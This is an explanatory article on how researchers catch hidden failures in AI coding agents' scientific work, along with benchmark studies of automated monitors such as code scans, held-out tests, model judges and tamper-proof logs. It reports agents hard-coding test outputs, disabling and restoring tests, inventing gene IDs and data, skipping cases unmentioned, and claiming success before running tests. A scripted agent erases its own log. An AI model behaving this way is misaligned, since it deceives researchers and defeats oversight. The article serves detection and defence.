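Jeremy Li and Andrew Ho, both of OpenAI, conceived the report and wrote the first draft, and OpenAI staff took part in three of the eight projects. The other contributors came from universities, research institutes and companies. The contributors reported their own results, and nobody independently reproduced all of them. OpenAI sells one of the agents involved, and The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes the report as part of the company's wider push into science. Successful projects were probably more likely to be included, although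 the contributors are frank about what went wrong.

Agents can help by finding old defects. The company MinosAI used OpenAI's models to examine BamSurgeon, a standard program that inserts known mutations into real DNA data so that researchers can test whether other programs detect them. BamSurgeon left a recognisable trace in almost 2,000 of the edited DNA fragments in each test run, which might have made the programs tested on this data seem better or worse than they were. MinosAI's replacement left the trace in fewer than one fragment per run on average and more than halved the error in how often each mutation appears. The replacement's code is proprietary, so outsiders can't inspect it.

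Agents also write tests that few academics would have time to write. James Ferguson's plotting library, kuva, now has more than 900 tests, each of which draws a plot. He still examines every plot by eye, because the agent would mark a plot as correct when its labels overlapped or an axis was wrong.

Faster programs make it practical for scientists to repeat checks on results they have no reason to doubt. Philip Ewels used AI agents to combine 15 quality checks for genetic data into one program, RustQC, which cut the running time on a large dataset from 15 hours 34 minutes to under 15 minutes. In the hypothetical calculation where seven failures produce results that look as expected, catching 40% of those failures instead of 10% would reduce the number of undetected false results from 6.9 to 4.8.

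The same projects also produced new hidden failures. When Andrew Bai and Ho had agents extend a statistics package called bayesm, one new method needed each parameter's variance, but the code returned 1 divided by the variance. The method still passed its comparison on one kind of model, because all the parameters there had similar variances and another part of the program compensated. It failed on a model where one parameter was about nine times as uncertain as the others. In another extension, predictions had a correlation of 0.991 with the original program's, but the averages of 11 of the 14 coefficients differed by more than the agreed tolerance. In a separate project, the agent wrote tests that passed but weren't valid, which Ferguson discovered only by reading the code.

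Bai, Ho and Ferguson caught these errors because they looked for them, often by comparing results against an older program. In seven of the eight projects, people made most of the decisions about what counted as correct. The report is therefore good evidence that agents can improve existing software under close supervision, but much weaker evidence about agents that work alone or about new analyses, which have no earlier program to check against.

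After the Chang case, Jeffrey advised using widely shared, well-tested programs. Agents can help maintain them, but they also make it easy for a laboratory to write its own data converter, which nobody else will test. Li and colleagues similarly worry that easy rewrites could spread expert attention over so many versions of a program that none is properly validated.

Whether agents reduce the number of false results depends on how many failures they prevent and how plausible the remaining ones look, neither of which the field report measures. Suppose that, in the invented calculation, 3 in 10 hidden failures matched expectations before researchers used agents and 7 in 10 do so afterwards. Agents would then have to cut hidden failures from 10 per 100 analyses to fewer than 6 to reduce the number of surviving false results.

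## How researchers notice

Researchers who have caught an AI assistant hiding a failure mostly say that something about the result bothered them first, and that they found the line of code responsible only after they went looking. In all the accounts below, a person was supervising the assistant. Some of the failures were ordinary bugs, but researchers noticed them from the same signs.

### Results that are too clean

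Schwartz began to distrust Claude's physics plots partly because they looked exactly as he had hoped. In *Claude the scientist(?)*, the neuroscientist Mike Cohen describes letting Claude direct much of a study of typing errors, using a public collection of 236 million keystrokes. According to a note that Claude contributed to the article, one analysis gave a correlation of −0.93, which Cohen thought too good. The two quantities probably moved together because of how the program calculated them. The climate scientist would get the same effect if an agent correlated each station's trend with its distance from the fastest trend. The result would be exactly −1 whatever the data.

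Cohen caught another problem by plotting all the values instead of only their averages. Claude had reported that people hold a key for about 85 milliseconds less before a mistake, but the median had barely changed. Most of the difference came from a minority of odd events caused by the mechanics of keyboards. A gap between mean and median is a reason to check for an error, but it doesn't prove there is one. The ten stations, for example, have a mean trend of 0.26 and a median of 0.20 because the mountains really have warmed faster.

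A very low error rate can also come from having almost no data. Braun's *Coding Agents doing Science... not well* describes an agent that enthusiastically reported a 1% error in a class of data with only five data points.

### Values that cannot be right

A wrong magnitude is easiest to notice when the number describes something familiar. In *AI Generated Code Looked Right, but the Data Was Wrong*, Płoński (2026) had an AI tool load a table of diabetes patients, and the first patient appeared to have had 148 pregnancies. An extra comma in the file had shifted the columns, so blood glucose appeared under "Pregnancies". The table had the expected 768 rows and 9 columns, so counting them would not have exposed the error. Płoński's tool also flagged the strange values, but he develops and sells it and therefore has a reason to mention this.

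Sometimes a result has a believable size but the wrong direction. In *I almost sent wrong figures to my collaborators*, the bioinformatician Tang describes two figures that Claude Code had made from a drug experiment. One showed the genes in "cluster 2" as more active, while the other showed their DNA as less accessible, the opposite of what would be expected. The plotting package had numbered the clusters separately in each figure, so "cluster 2" meant different genes. Tang noticed the problem from the biology, not by reading the code. Once he described the contradiction, Claude found the cause in minutes.

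This only works if the scientist's expectation is correct. *Coding and Data Analysis* recounts how its lecturer built an entire study on historical weather believing that high values of a drought index meant dry years, when they meant wet ones. No AI was involved, but a program that silently reversed the index would have given him the pattern he expected.

### Runs that take the wrong amount of time

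The same lecturer became suspicious of Claude's stored coefficients because they changed instantly. A run can also be suspiciously slow. In The Transmitter's *AI-assisted coding*, the neuroscientist Russell Poldrack describes asking Claude Code to rewrite a brain-imaging tool to run faster on his computer's graphics processor. Claude claimed success, but a quick test showed that the new version was much slower than the original and did not use the graphics processor. After several hours of debugging, Claude concluded that the algorithm could not work on that hardware.

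Poldrack is not an expert on graphics processors, and he did not need to be one to compare two running times. But timing only helps with heavy computations. The ten-station program finishes in a fraction of a second whether it reads seven files or ten.

### Missing rows and missing cases

The closest real parallel to the ten stations is in *Claude Code isn't going to replace data engineers (yet)* (rmoff, 2026), where the data engineer Robin Moffatt describes asking Claude Code to build a database from the UK's flood-monitoring service and to keep fixing errors until the build passed. The build did pass, but the loading script had requested 2,000 stations, the most that the service returns at once, and received 1,493. There are about 5,458, so the database lacked almost three quarters of them.

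There was no error to suppress, because the service had answered the request it received. Moffatt writes that the gap becomes evident only when someone wonders why so many river readings have no matching station. A count of exactly 2,000 might have led someone to suspect a limit sooner, but 1,493 looks like a real total.

Braun's agent lost cases by giving a simulation a 30-second time limit that he had not asked for. Nine of the 20 cases timed out, and the agent did not mention this in its summary. The slow cases in a simulation are often the difficult ones, so the remaining 11 may have been unrepresentative, as the lowland stations are.

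### Values that nobody can trace

In *Claude invented my gene IDs*, the bioinformatician Tang describes asking Claude Code to highlight certain genes on a plot. He gave their everyday names, but the data used Ensembl identifiers, which consist of "ENSG" followed by 11 digits. Claude could not match the names to the identifiers, so it invented identifiers in the right format and gave no warning.

Tang caught this by checking the table that matched gene names to codes, and by seeing that his positive control, a gene he knew should be more active, was in the wrong place on the plot. The table was the more direct check, because a reference database shows whether a code exists and which gene it belongs to. The control gene could also have exposed other kinds of error, but it would reveal mislabelling only if Claude had mislabelled that particular gene.

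A lead statistician writing for Boston University found missing results and wrong statistics that an AI model's own quality control had missed. The statistician then read the code by hand and found that the model had replaced established methods with its own approach, based on a web search, without disclosing the change.

The climate scientist can pick one number in the agent's report and ask for the file and calculation that produced it. For a mean of 0.26, she should receive ten named trends that she can average herself. If the function just returns 0.26, no such list exists, and she can check any list the agent supplies against the station files.

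### Answers that change under questioning

Schwartz got an admission from Claude when he asked about one suspicious logarithm. General questions were much less useful. A few days later, he asked Claude to look for any remaining mistakes and it found none, although it adjusted the uncertainty plot around that time.

The epidemiologist Adam Kucharski tested this with data that contained nothing to find. Kucharski, in *The era of the statisticAIn?*, generated random values for 100 imaginary people and asked Claude Code for interesting patterns. It reported that more educated people have fewer leisure activities, with a p-value of 0.019, which means that chance alone would produce a link at least this strong about 2% of the time. Kucharski asked whether this was robust, given how many comparisons Claude had made. Claude then multiplied the p-value by its roughly 25 tests,

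25 × 0.019 = 0.475,

and concluded that nothing in the data was significant.

That was the right conclusion, but Claude may not have reached it by a sound method. In a new session on the same data, Claude reported that women had twice as many leisure activities as men, with a p-value of 0.0001. Multiplied by 25, the p-value is 0.0025, still significant. Claude had claimed to compare all the groups in the first session, so it should have found this difference then too. It may have missed a comparison in the first session, miscalculated in the second, or used different tests in the two. In any case, Claude's retraction was no better evidence than its original claim that it had examined everything.

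Schwartz warns that Claude gave the answer he seemed to want when he pressed it for long enough. So a changed answer shows that the first one had weak support, but not that the second is correct. The climate scientist could test for this by questioning a number she knows is right. If she asks "Shouldn't the lowland trend be 0.30?" and the agent agrees, its agreement on other points is weak evidence.

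An agent's explanation of an anomaly also needs checking. When 5% of the rows in Braun's dataset had missing values, the agent blamed a "data issue". Braun knew that the dataset was carefully maintained and that many teams used it, so he suspected that he and the agent had misunderstood it. Cohen describes a similar episode, in which Claude twice gave confident explanations that were wrong.

### Failures without a warning sign

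All of these accounts describe failures that somebody noticed. Nobody writes about a failure that stays hidden behind a normal-looking result, so the accounts can't show what share of failures researchers catch or which sign is the most reliable. Absurd values may come up often only because they are easy to see and make a good story.

The people who wrote these accounts were also unusually alert. Kucharski and Moffatt were deliberately testing what an agent could do, and several others have years of experience checking data. Most of them used Claude, perhaps only because it was popular with people who write about such problems. Claude's note in Cohen's article says that without Cohen's checks, the paper would have looked just as polished and been wrong in at least three places "we now know about".

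Planting errors would give a better estimate of how often researchers notice them. If a researcher hid 20 faults in analyses and colleagues found 12, the detection rate for faults of that kind would be 60%. Kucharski's test with random data was a small version of this, but he knew the answer in advance, so it measured Claude's performance rather than a reader's ability to notice errors.

The scientist would probably not notice that the ten-station program skips the mountain files. Its result of 0.20 is a believable trend, it runs at a normal speed, and each of the seven trends comes from a real file. To find the problem, the scientist would have to check the program without a reason to suspect it.

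### Four checks by hand

The climate scientist can run the following checks in a copy of her project folder, and the first three don't require her to know the correct mean.

To check what went into the result, she prints `len(trends)`, the number of trends the program averages, and compares it with her own list of ten. Printing `len(station_files)` would be useless, because that counts the files she asked for. *Writing scientific code using agents* (2025), from Fred Hutch, a cancer research centre in Seattle, recommends finding the expected numbers in the original papers and documentation, and having the program stop if its own numbers don't match.

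If the researcher moves all ten input files out of the folder, a correct program stops and reports the first missing file. The program that fills in zeros prints 0.00, the one that generates fake records prints about 0.25, and the one with a stored answer prints 0.26. The two versions that skip files also stop, but with a divide-by-zero error, because they have skipped every file.

Removing a single lowland file is a more sensitive test if she leaves its name in the list. The correct program still stops, while every faulty version prints a number. A number can have an innocent explanation, such as a saved copy of the data elsewhere, but she should find that copy before accepting the explanation.

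**Change the input by a known amount.** She adds 0.01 °C to every temperature for each year since the record began, which raises each station's trend by 0.10 °C per decade. The mean should then rise by

0.10 × k × m / n,

where m is the number of stations whose real data reach the mean, n is the number the program divides by, and k is any factor it multiplies by afterwards. For a correct program, k = 1 and m = n = 10, so the rise is 0.10. With three zeros or three invented stations, m falls to 7 while n stays at 10, and the rise is 0.07. The version that skips files and multiplies by 1.3 gives 0.10 × 1.3 × 7 / 7 = 0.13. A stored answer doesn't move.

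The result from the plain version that skips files rises by 0.10 × 7 / 7 = 0.10, the same as the result from the correct version. This check therefore doesn't reveal the skipped files, but the count of seven stations does.

She has to keep the decimal commas when she saves the changed mountain files. If her software writes decimal points instead, the faulty program can read all ten files, and she is no longer testing the failure.

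**Working out a small case by hand.** She picks one lowland and one mountain station and averages their trends by hand: (0.20 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.30. Then she runs the program on those two files. The Fred Hutch guide suggests a similar miniature version for large pipelines, written to be as readable as possible. The small case must include the difficult kind of input, here the mountain station, because on two lowland stations all of the faulty versions except the one with the 1.3 factor would correctly print 0.20.

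| Version of the program | Normal result | Stations averaged | One lowland file removed | Rise after adding 0.10 | One lowland and one mountain station |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.26 | 10 | Stops | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Skips the mountain files | 0.20 | 7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Fills in zeros | 0.14 | 10 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Invents trends of 0.25 | 0.215 | 10 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.225 |
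| Returns 0.26 for ten stations | 0.26 | None | 0.26 | 0 | Stops |
| Skips files, multiplies by 1.3 | 0.26 | 7 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.26 |

The figures for invented trends are based on the assumption that the random variation cancels out. In practice the variation would differ from run to run, so running the unchanged program twice might reveal that a trend was invented.

Two of the checks expose all five faulty versions here, but they wouldn't catch every fault. A missing file doesn't expose the program that averages Fahrenheit and Celsius trends, because that program stops just as the correct one does. The small case does expose it, because the program prints (0.20 + 0.72) / 2 = 0.46 instead of 0.30.

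In a more complicated analysis, the scientist may not know exactly how much the result should change. She can still give the program data with no effect in them, as Kucharski did. If every temperature in all ten files is the same, the mean trend should be 0. The program with invented mountain trends would print 0.075, and the one with the stored answer would still print 0.26. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* builds on the same idea, altering the input to test whether an agent can tell a real signal from noise.

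Many fields have their own versions of these checks. In Schwartz's project, one tested whether the prediction was independent of an arbitrary scale introduced during the calculation. Another tested whether the new formula agreed with simpler ones where those are known to hold. Each check exposed bugs. Claude could do one in about five minutes, but Schwartz had to tell it which checks to do.

### What reading the code requires

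A person can find a hidden failure by reading the code only if they know what the analysis should do and recognise when a line does something else. *Vibe coding for science* (Jones, 2026) reports that Richard Morey, a psychologist who studies statistics, asked an AI tool for an interactive display based on a t-test, a standard way to compare averages. The display was labelled "t-test", but the code used a z-test, a simpler method that is unreliable for small samples. Morey, who had already written the program once himself, found the error by reading the code.

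Little of this would be visible in the output. If the ten stations are treated as a random sample, the t method gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.19 to 0.33 for the mean trend and the z method gives 0.20 to 0.32, and either interval would look reasonable in a paper.

A missing line of code is harder to spot than a wrong one. The chapter *Coding with AI* in Poldrack's open textbook, *Better Code, Better Science*, describes asking ChatGPT in two separate chats for a function that fits a straight line or its equivalent in several variables. The second function lacked the step that adds an intercept, which lets the line cross the vertical axis anywhere. Suppose the climate scientist's program used such a function, with calendar years as input, on a station with an average temperature of 10 °C. The fitted line would have to pass through 0 °C in the year 0, so its slope would be about 10 / 2000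 = 0.005 °C per year. The program would report a trend of about 0.05 °C per decade whether the station had warmed or cooled.

A domain expert may know that mountains warm faster than lowlands but miss such a line because she doesn't know that `continue` inside an `except` block discards a station. A professional programmer would know that, but might consider it good practice and not know that the mountain stations matter. Someone who writes an analysis also has to decide what to do about each unreadable file, whereas someone who reads the finished code may not realise there was a decision. Stanford Data Science points out that most scientists have no formal training in software engineering. *AI-assisted coding* leaves open whether people can learn to review code well without first learning to write it.

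Tim Hobbs, a theoretical physicist, told Jones that finding errors in AI code takes "extraordinary effort and expert domain knowledge", and that working out what went wrong can be as hard as writing the program from scratch. An ecological modeller found that the mistakes tend to be in critical parts of the code, so reading a random sample of lines is a poor strategy (*Vibe coding with AI agents is not for scientists*, R-bloggers, 2025). *Ten Simple Rules for AI-Assisted Coding in Science* (2025) warns researchers against accepting code they cannot evaluate.

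One way round this is to have an agent translate the code into mathematics. The Fred Hutch guide recommends this for mathematical programs. A faithful translation of the version that skips files would be

mean trend = (1 / |L|) × Σ bᵢ, summed over the stations i in L,

where bᵢ is the trend of station i, L is the set of stations whose files load, and |L| is their number. A climate scientist who can't read Python would probably ask why the average covers L instead of all ten stations. The translation can be wrong too, so it gives her a question to ask rather than a proof.

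Scientists can also have someone better qualified read the code. Rosemarie Wilton, a molecular biologist with no coding experience, uses AI tools to try out ways of processing data on viruses in wastewater. She told Jones that if an approach worked well, she would ask her laboratory's data-science division to code it properly before, for example, sending results to the state health department.

Some code is hard to read because the user barely sees it. Braun's agent did much of its analysis in short temporary scripts, which his screen cut off. He wrote a note marked "CRITICAL" telling the agent to explain what each script did, but it failed to do so about 80% of the time.

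### Asking a model to check

A second model can read code that a scientist can't, and it doesn't get tired. Schwartz had Claude write out every calculation in more detail than the paper needed, then gave them to GPT and Gemini. The models caught each other's errors, and GPT solved an integral that Claude had failed to solve. Schwartz took agreement among all three as a good sign.

But he found a few cases where all three had missed the same terms. None of them seemed able to apply a standard convention for removing infinities from a calculation, and they couldn't account for a leftover log(4π). Models trained on many of the same textbooks and papers may well share such gaps.

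An invented calculation shows what shared gaps do to a cross-check. Suppose a project contains 100 errors and each of three models misses 20. If they miss errors independently, all three miss

100 × 0.2³ = 0.8,

or fewer than one. Now suppose that 10 of the 100 errors are of a kind that no model recognises. Each model still misses 20 in total, but these are the same 10 plus a random 10 of the other 90. All three together then miss

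10 + 90 × (10 / 90)³ ≈ 10.1.

A scientist who saw only how well each model did on its own couldn't tell these two situations apart. In the second, adding a fourth model would hardly help.

Schwartz also learned to repeat "check again" until Claude found nothing new. This finds more mistakes than asking once, but Claude can stop finding new ones while serious errors remain. Cohen asked a fresh instance of Claude for a review, and it caught some of the first instance's errors. A new session isn't biased by the earlier conversation, although it is still the same model.

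Braun set up a second agent to challenge results and look for other explanations. He was pleased with its answers, but it didn't control the work. He had to watch the main agent himself or call in the second one by hand, so he still needed to notice when to challenge a result.

The reviewing model also needs the station files, the code and the climate scientist's original request. With these, it can count the files that load. If she gives it only a table of ten trends, three of them invented, it can do little more than judge whether they look plausible. She should ask for specific values, such as the first and last temperature that the program read from each station, and compare a few of them with the files herself.

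This checking takes time. Cohen's exchanges with Claude were fast, but there were many of them and he checked each output carefully. He wasn't sure he had finished any sooner than he would have without AI.

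## Automated checks of code, data and logs

Checking by hand is slow, so several groups have tried to automate it. An automated check reads some of the agent's code, data or logs and flags anything suspicious. It can miss a hidden failure or raise a false alarm, and people soon ignore one that raises many false alarms. The measurements below all come from agents that worked alone, mostly on programming tasks or machine learning research. A scientist can run many of the same checks on an assistant she supervises.

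### Scanning the code

The cheapest checks read the code without running it. One scan looks for broad exception handlers, such as `except Exception`. Another looks for calls to random-number generators, because invented measurements usually need some variation to look real. A third compares the values typed into the program with the expected values in the tests. On versions of the ten-station program, they would give these results:

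| Version | Broad handlers | Random numbers | Test values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skips files with `except Exception` | Flagged | – | – |
| Skips files with `except ValueError` | – | – | – |
| Invents mountain records | Flagged | Flagged | – |
| Returns 0.26 for ten stations | – | – | Flagged |
| Skips files with `except Exception`, multiplies by 1.3 | Flagged | – | – |
| Averages Fahrenheit and Celsius trends | – | – | – |
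| Correct, with random resampling to estimate uncertainty | – | Flagged | – |

Changing `Exception` to `ValueError` removes the flag, but the program still drops the three mountain stations. The scan for random numbers, by contrast, raises false alarms, because much sound research code uses them. Kuznetsov and colleagues avoid some of these by flagging generated values only in variables that should hold climate-model output. An agent could still get past a scan for random numbers by inventing a perfectly smooth record.

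Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, measured how well the third kind of scan works. Three Claude 5.5 models attempted programming puzzles from ImpossibleBench, both in their original form and with tests altered so that no correct program could pass. The models produced 55 cheats, all of them special cases in the code, and 202 honest passes on the unaltered puzzles. The rule that matches typed-in test values flagged none of the honest passes. It caught 20 of the 44 cheats that Ghosh had not used to develop it, or 45%, well below the 80% target Ghosh had set in advance.

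Many of the missed cheats contained no distinctive value to match. Some returned 0 whenever the input was 0, and others replaced the required calculation with a rule that happened to fit the test.

### Detecting edited tests

Software can detect an edited test by comparing the test file at the end of a run with a saved copy. The comparison reliably shows whether the file differs, but not whether the change did any harm.

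*EvilGenie*, first published in November 2025 and revised in May 2026, compared this check with held-out tests and model judges. It gave 154 hard programming puzzles to three commercial agents: Codex with GPT-5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each agent could read and edit the visible tests. The check flagged only correct solutions. In five or six runs (the paper gives both numbers), Gemini deleted the testing script after its solution had passed, probably out of a habit of tidying up its own test files. In one other run, Gemini changed the script, but the code it submitted was correct.

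Comparing only the first and last versions of a file also misses temporary edits. In three of Ghosh's runs, Claude Sonnet 5.5 disabled the test it couldn't pass, ran the other tests and then restored the original. The final files showed no change, so the edit was visible only in the record of individual commands. Making tests read-only, one of the measures in ImpossibleBench, would prevent both kinds of edit.

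### Held-out tests

Held-out tests, like those in SpecBench, can also flag special cases, no matter how the agent coded them. The two-station case from the hand checks, with its known answer of 0.30, would work well as a held-out test, as long as the scientist keeps it out of the project folder.

*EvilGenie* held back 30% of each puzzle's tests, up to ten. Across the three agents, 14 solutions passed all the visible tests and failed at least one held-out test:

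| What the solution did | Solutions |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking, such as hard-coded outputs | 7 |
| A shortcut that works only for some inputs | 3 |
| An honest attempt that was too slow | 3 |
| An honest attempt that missed an unusual case | 1 |

Four of the 14 alarms were therefore triggered by honest mistakes. The distinction matters if the aim is to catch cheating, but a scientist would want to know about those four mistakes as well.

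The paper's tables add up to 14 reward hacks, so the held-out tests exposed half of them. Three of the others failed even the visible tests, so they would not have misled anyone. The remaining four passed everything. One was the correct solution for which Gemini had changed the script, and the other three were on faulty puzzles, where the tests reject some valid answers. Three of Claude's shortcuts also passed every test without solving the problem in general, because the tests included too few difficult inputs.

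*TestJack* tries to fill such gaps by writing new tests after the agent has finished. An auditing model reads the solution, looks for requirements it may have missed, and writes a test for each. It keeps a test only if a known correct solution passes it, and a second model then rejects any test of something the task didn't require. For example, one task required an agent to produce a smaller compressed file, but the official test compared only the lengths. The agent cut the end off the file, so a test that tried to decompress it would have failed.

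These tests refuted 1,545 of 4,487 solutions (34.4%) that had passed the official tests of five programming benchmarks. The share ranged from 7.6% to 53.6% across the benchmarks. The refuted solutions include some in which agents overlooked requirements as well as deliberate hacks, so the share isn't a rate of cheating. The method needs a correct solution to compare with, which a scientist writing a new analysis usually doesn't have.

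### A second model as judge

*EvilGenie* also asked other language models to judge the agents' code, giving them only the problem and the final solution. On puzzles with sound tests, GPT-5 caught every reward hack by Codex and Claude, with one false alarm. Across all puzzles, including the faulty ones, it missed 2 of 11 hacks and wrongly flagged 3 of the other 297 solutions. (The paper reports 12 hacks, but its tables add up to 11.) Both misses involved a puzzle with an incorrect test. The judge never saw the tests, so code written to satisfy the incorrect one probably looked like an honest mistake.

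The judge didn't have to be the newest model. GPT-4.1 made no errors on the puzzles with sound tests, although the much older GPT-3.5 missed 6 of the 11 hacks overall. Eleven hacks are too few to rank the better judges reliably.

Ghosh compared a judge with fixed rules on the same runs. The judge was Claude Sonnet 5.5, and the fixed rules looked for edited tests, typed-in test values, attempts to use the network and similar signs:

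| Check | Cheats caught | Honest passes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reading the full record | 55 of 55 | 5 of 202 |
| Judge reading only the agent's final report | 55 of 55 | 5 of 202 |
| All fixed rules | 27 of 55 | 5 of 202 |

The judge's flags on honest passes had some basis. Three were for agents that had adapted their code to fit a test that was wrong in the original puzzle collection, and the rest were for attempts to install software without permission.

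The judge could work from the report alone because every agent that had cheated admitted it there. Ghosh had asked each one to tell the user what it changed, why, and "anything they should know". Without that request, Sonnet and Opus mentioned none of their 52 special cases, mostly because they wrote no text for the user. A scientist can make the same request at the end of any session with very little effort. The agents' openness may not carry over to other models, since most reports on cheating runs in Ozer and Nti's experiment were less open.

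Longer programs are also harder to judge. According to *EvilGenie*, METR's judge wrongly flagged 4.6% of honest runs on more complex tasks, and the judges in ImpossibleBench did substantially worse on repairs to real software than on single-function puzzles. A research analysis with a dozen scripts and several data files is more like the repairs than the puzzles.

### A record the agent cannot edit

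A judge that reads the agent's log needs a complete log. Many agents run on the same computer that stores their log, so they could change it. Ghosh's system keeps its own record outside the part of the computer that the agent can reach. It gives each command and result a digital signature, which stops matching if anyone alters the text later.

Ghosh demonstrated the risk with scripted agents, which follow fixed steps and contain no language model. One of them read a planted password, sent it out and then removed both commands from its own log. A simple keyword-based judge found nothing wrong in the edited log, but the signed record still contained both commands. In 40 runs, Claude Sonnet 5.5 never tampered with its log. The scripted demonstration shows that tampering would work, but gives no evidence that current models do it.

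In those 40 runs, the judge caught the one special case, which the fixed rules missed. A counter in the operating system recorded an attempt to use the network that the judge didn't notice. The record also showed that in five runs, the agent wrote a report saying that the tests passed before it had run them. All five agents corrected their reports when the tests failed, so the final versions don't show the false claim. Ghosh concludes that the record should serve as evidence for a judge, not replace it.

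Ghosh is the paper's only author and wrote the signing tool, so an independent trial would be valuable. A signature also proves little if the agent or its owner can access the signing key, and outsiders have only Ghosh's word that the agents couldn't.

Telling the agent about the check can prevent some cheating. On 60 puzzles with one altered test value, Sonnet cheated on 22 under the basic instructions. Ghosh then added one sentence:

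| Added sentence | Puzzles with cheating |
|---|---|
| None | 22 of 60 |
| An AI reviewer will read the full transcript | 8 of 60 |
| A person will review the work | 6 of 60 |
| The session is recorded | 6 of 60 |
| Do not special-case tests | 1 of 60 |

Sonnet passed about as many of the unaltered puzzles as before. The plain rule against special-casing worked at least as well as any threat of inspection, so both may have worked mainly by making clear what the user wanted. In another experiment, Ghosh gave Sonnet an extra tool and falsely described it as unrecorded. Sonnet cheated on only 4 of 60 puzzles and didn't use that tool to write any of the cheats.

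The same model never cheated on Ozer and Nti's small tasks, so the basic rate of 22 in 60 may not hold in other set-ups.

### Auditing a whole study from its logs

Some problems can be found only by checking how an agent arrived at its result. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) of Carnegie Mellon looked for four such problems in Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist-v2, two systems that carry out machine learning research and write papers about it. They invented a task, sorting sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that the models couldn't have seen the answers in training.

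| Pitfall | Agent Laboratory | AI Scientist-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy datasets | Picked the first four on the list in 82% of its selections | Picked from the easiest group 47% of the time when it saw earlier best scores, and 18% when it did not |
| Training on the test data | Not found | Not found |
| Reporting only flattering measures | Choice depended on the order in the instructions | Often replaced the requested measures with others |
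| Selecting results by their test score | Found | Found |

To test for the last pitfall, Luo and colleagues took five versions of a study and reversed their test scores, so that the version with the best training results now had the worst test score. AI Scientist-v2 picked that version 82% of the time before the change and 31.5% afterwards. In Agent Laboratory, the share fell from 78.5% to 43.5%. Both systems were evidently using test scores to decide which version to report. Choosing this way makes a method look better than it is, because some versions score well by luck.

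The researchers also found invented data. To catch systems that trained on the test data, they had secretly made 20% or 30% of the test labels wrong, so even a perfect method could agree with only 80% or 70% of them. AI Scientist-v2 nevertheless reported 100% in three of its 20 runs and 97.5% in another, without having looked at the test labels. In these four runs and one more, it had used only part of the data supplied or generated its own dataset, and the finished papers sometimes didn't mention this.

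Checking for scores above a known limit is useful, but it doesn't catch every case. In one run, Agent Laboratory also replaced the data with an artificial set, apparently to save time, and reported a score of 66%, below the limit of 70%. The paper didn't disclose the substitution, but the explanation was in the log.

Luo and colleagues then tested whether an auditing model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could detect the four pitfalls. For each pitfall, they prepared 200 examples, half of which contained it. The auditor read either the paper alone or the paper with the logs and code:

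| | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on easy datasets | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Correct on training with test data | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Correct on flattering measures | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Correct on selection by test score | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| Correct overall | 51.4% | 74.0% |
| Pitfalls caught | 47.0% | 78.3% |
| Sound examples wrongly flagged | 44.3% | 30.0% |

With only the paper, the auditor did little better than guessing, which would be right half the time. Logs and code helped a lot, but it still flagged 30% of sound papers, which is a high rate of false alarms. If 100 of 1,000 papers contained a pitfall, the auditor would catch 78 of them and also flag 270 of the 900 sound papers, so only 78 of its 348 flags (22%) would be right. An editor could use it to decide which papers to examine first, but its flags are too unreliable to decide which papers to reject.

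The researchers had to insert some of the pitfalls by hand because the systems rarely or never produced them. The inserted pitfalls may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. The researchers also didn't measure how well the auditor spots invented data, which would matter more for hidden failures. A newer auditing model might well do better than Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### Requiring evidence for each claim

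Software can also block a claim until the agent supplies evidence. *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (Chen, 2025) describes a system that does this with two gates. Before a task starts, the first gate checks that the plan names the files, measurements and run record that would prove success. After the task, the second gate looks for them in MLflow, a program that records experiments. It confirms that the run exists and finished and that the promised files are there. If the plan sets a range for a measurement, the gate also checks that the result falls within it.

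Chen tried the system on eight tasks, such as loading a dataset and training a model to match images with text:

| System | Result on eight tasks |
|---|---|
| Instructions to reflect and criticise, no gates | 8 claimed as successful, 0 verified |
| Second gate only | 2 failed verification |
| Both gates | 7 verified, 1 blocked before it started |

Chen describes the first result as "100% hallucination", which overstates the evidence. That system was not required to record anything in MLflow, so it could have done a task properly and left no record. The experiment shows that the agent claimed success without evidence on all eight tasks, but some of those claims may have been true. Eight tasks is also a very small sample. The gates added only about 8% to the running time, so trying the method would at least cause little delay.

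A program can easily pass the second gate by accident. If the climate scientist's plan requires only a finished run, a results file and a trend between −1 and 1, the program that skips the mountain files passes with a trend of 0.20. It would fail if the plan also required it to record the number of stations it had read, and required that number to be ten. An agent could still pass by recording "10" without counting the stations, because MLflow stores whatever the program sends it.

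A range check, which tests whether a value is a plausible size, also accepts a correct value in the wrong place. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) gave agents data tools that sometimes returned corrupted output. In one case, the output assigned the treatment group's correct value to the control group. The basic agent repeated the error, but a version with an added safeguard went back to the table's rows and corrected the group.

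### Testing the conclusion on shuffled data

The remaining check tests whether the agent's conclusion depends on the data, without examining the code. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley and Microsoft, tested GPT-5.2-Codex on 11 real datasets, each with a yes-or-no question. The agent answered with a number from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes).

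For each dataset, the researchers ran the agent 100 times on the real data and 100 times on a version with every column shuffled separately, which removes any link between the columns for the agent to find. Within each set of 100, they made small changes that shouldn't affect the answer, such as adding an irrelevant column, hiding the column names or telling the agent that the user expects a yes.

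The researchers then applied two checks. The first asks whether the average answer on the real data is reliably above 50. The second measures how much the two sets of answers overlap:

OVL = ∫ min(f(x), g(x)) dx,

where f is the distribution of answers on the real data and g is the distribution on the shuffled data. An overlap of 0 means that the agent's answers are completely different, and 1 means that they are the same. To see how this works, suppose that the answers fall into three groups:

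| Answer | Real data | Shuffled data | Smaller share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 10% | 60% | 10% |
| Unsure | 20% | 30% | 20% |
| Yes | 70% | 10% | 10% |

The overlap is 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.40. The study's limit is 0.20, so this agent would fail the second check even though it usually answers yes on the real data.

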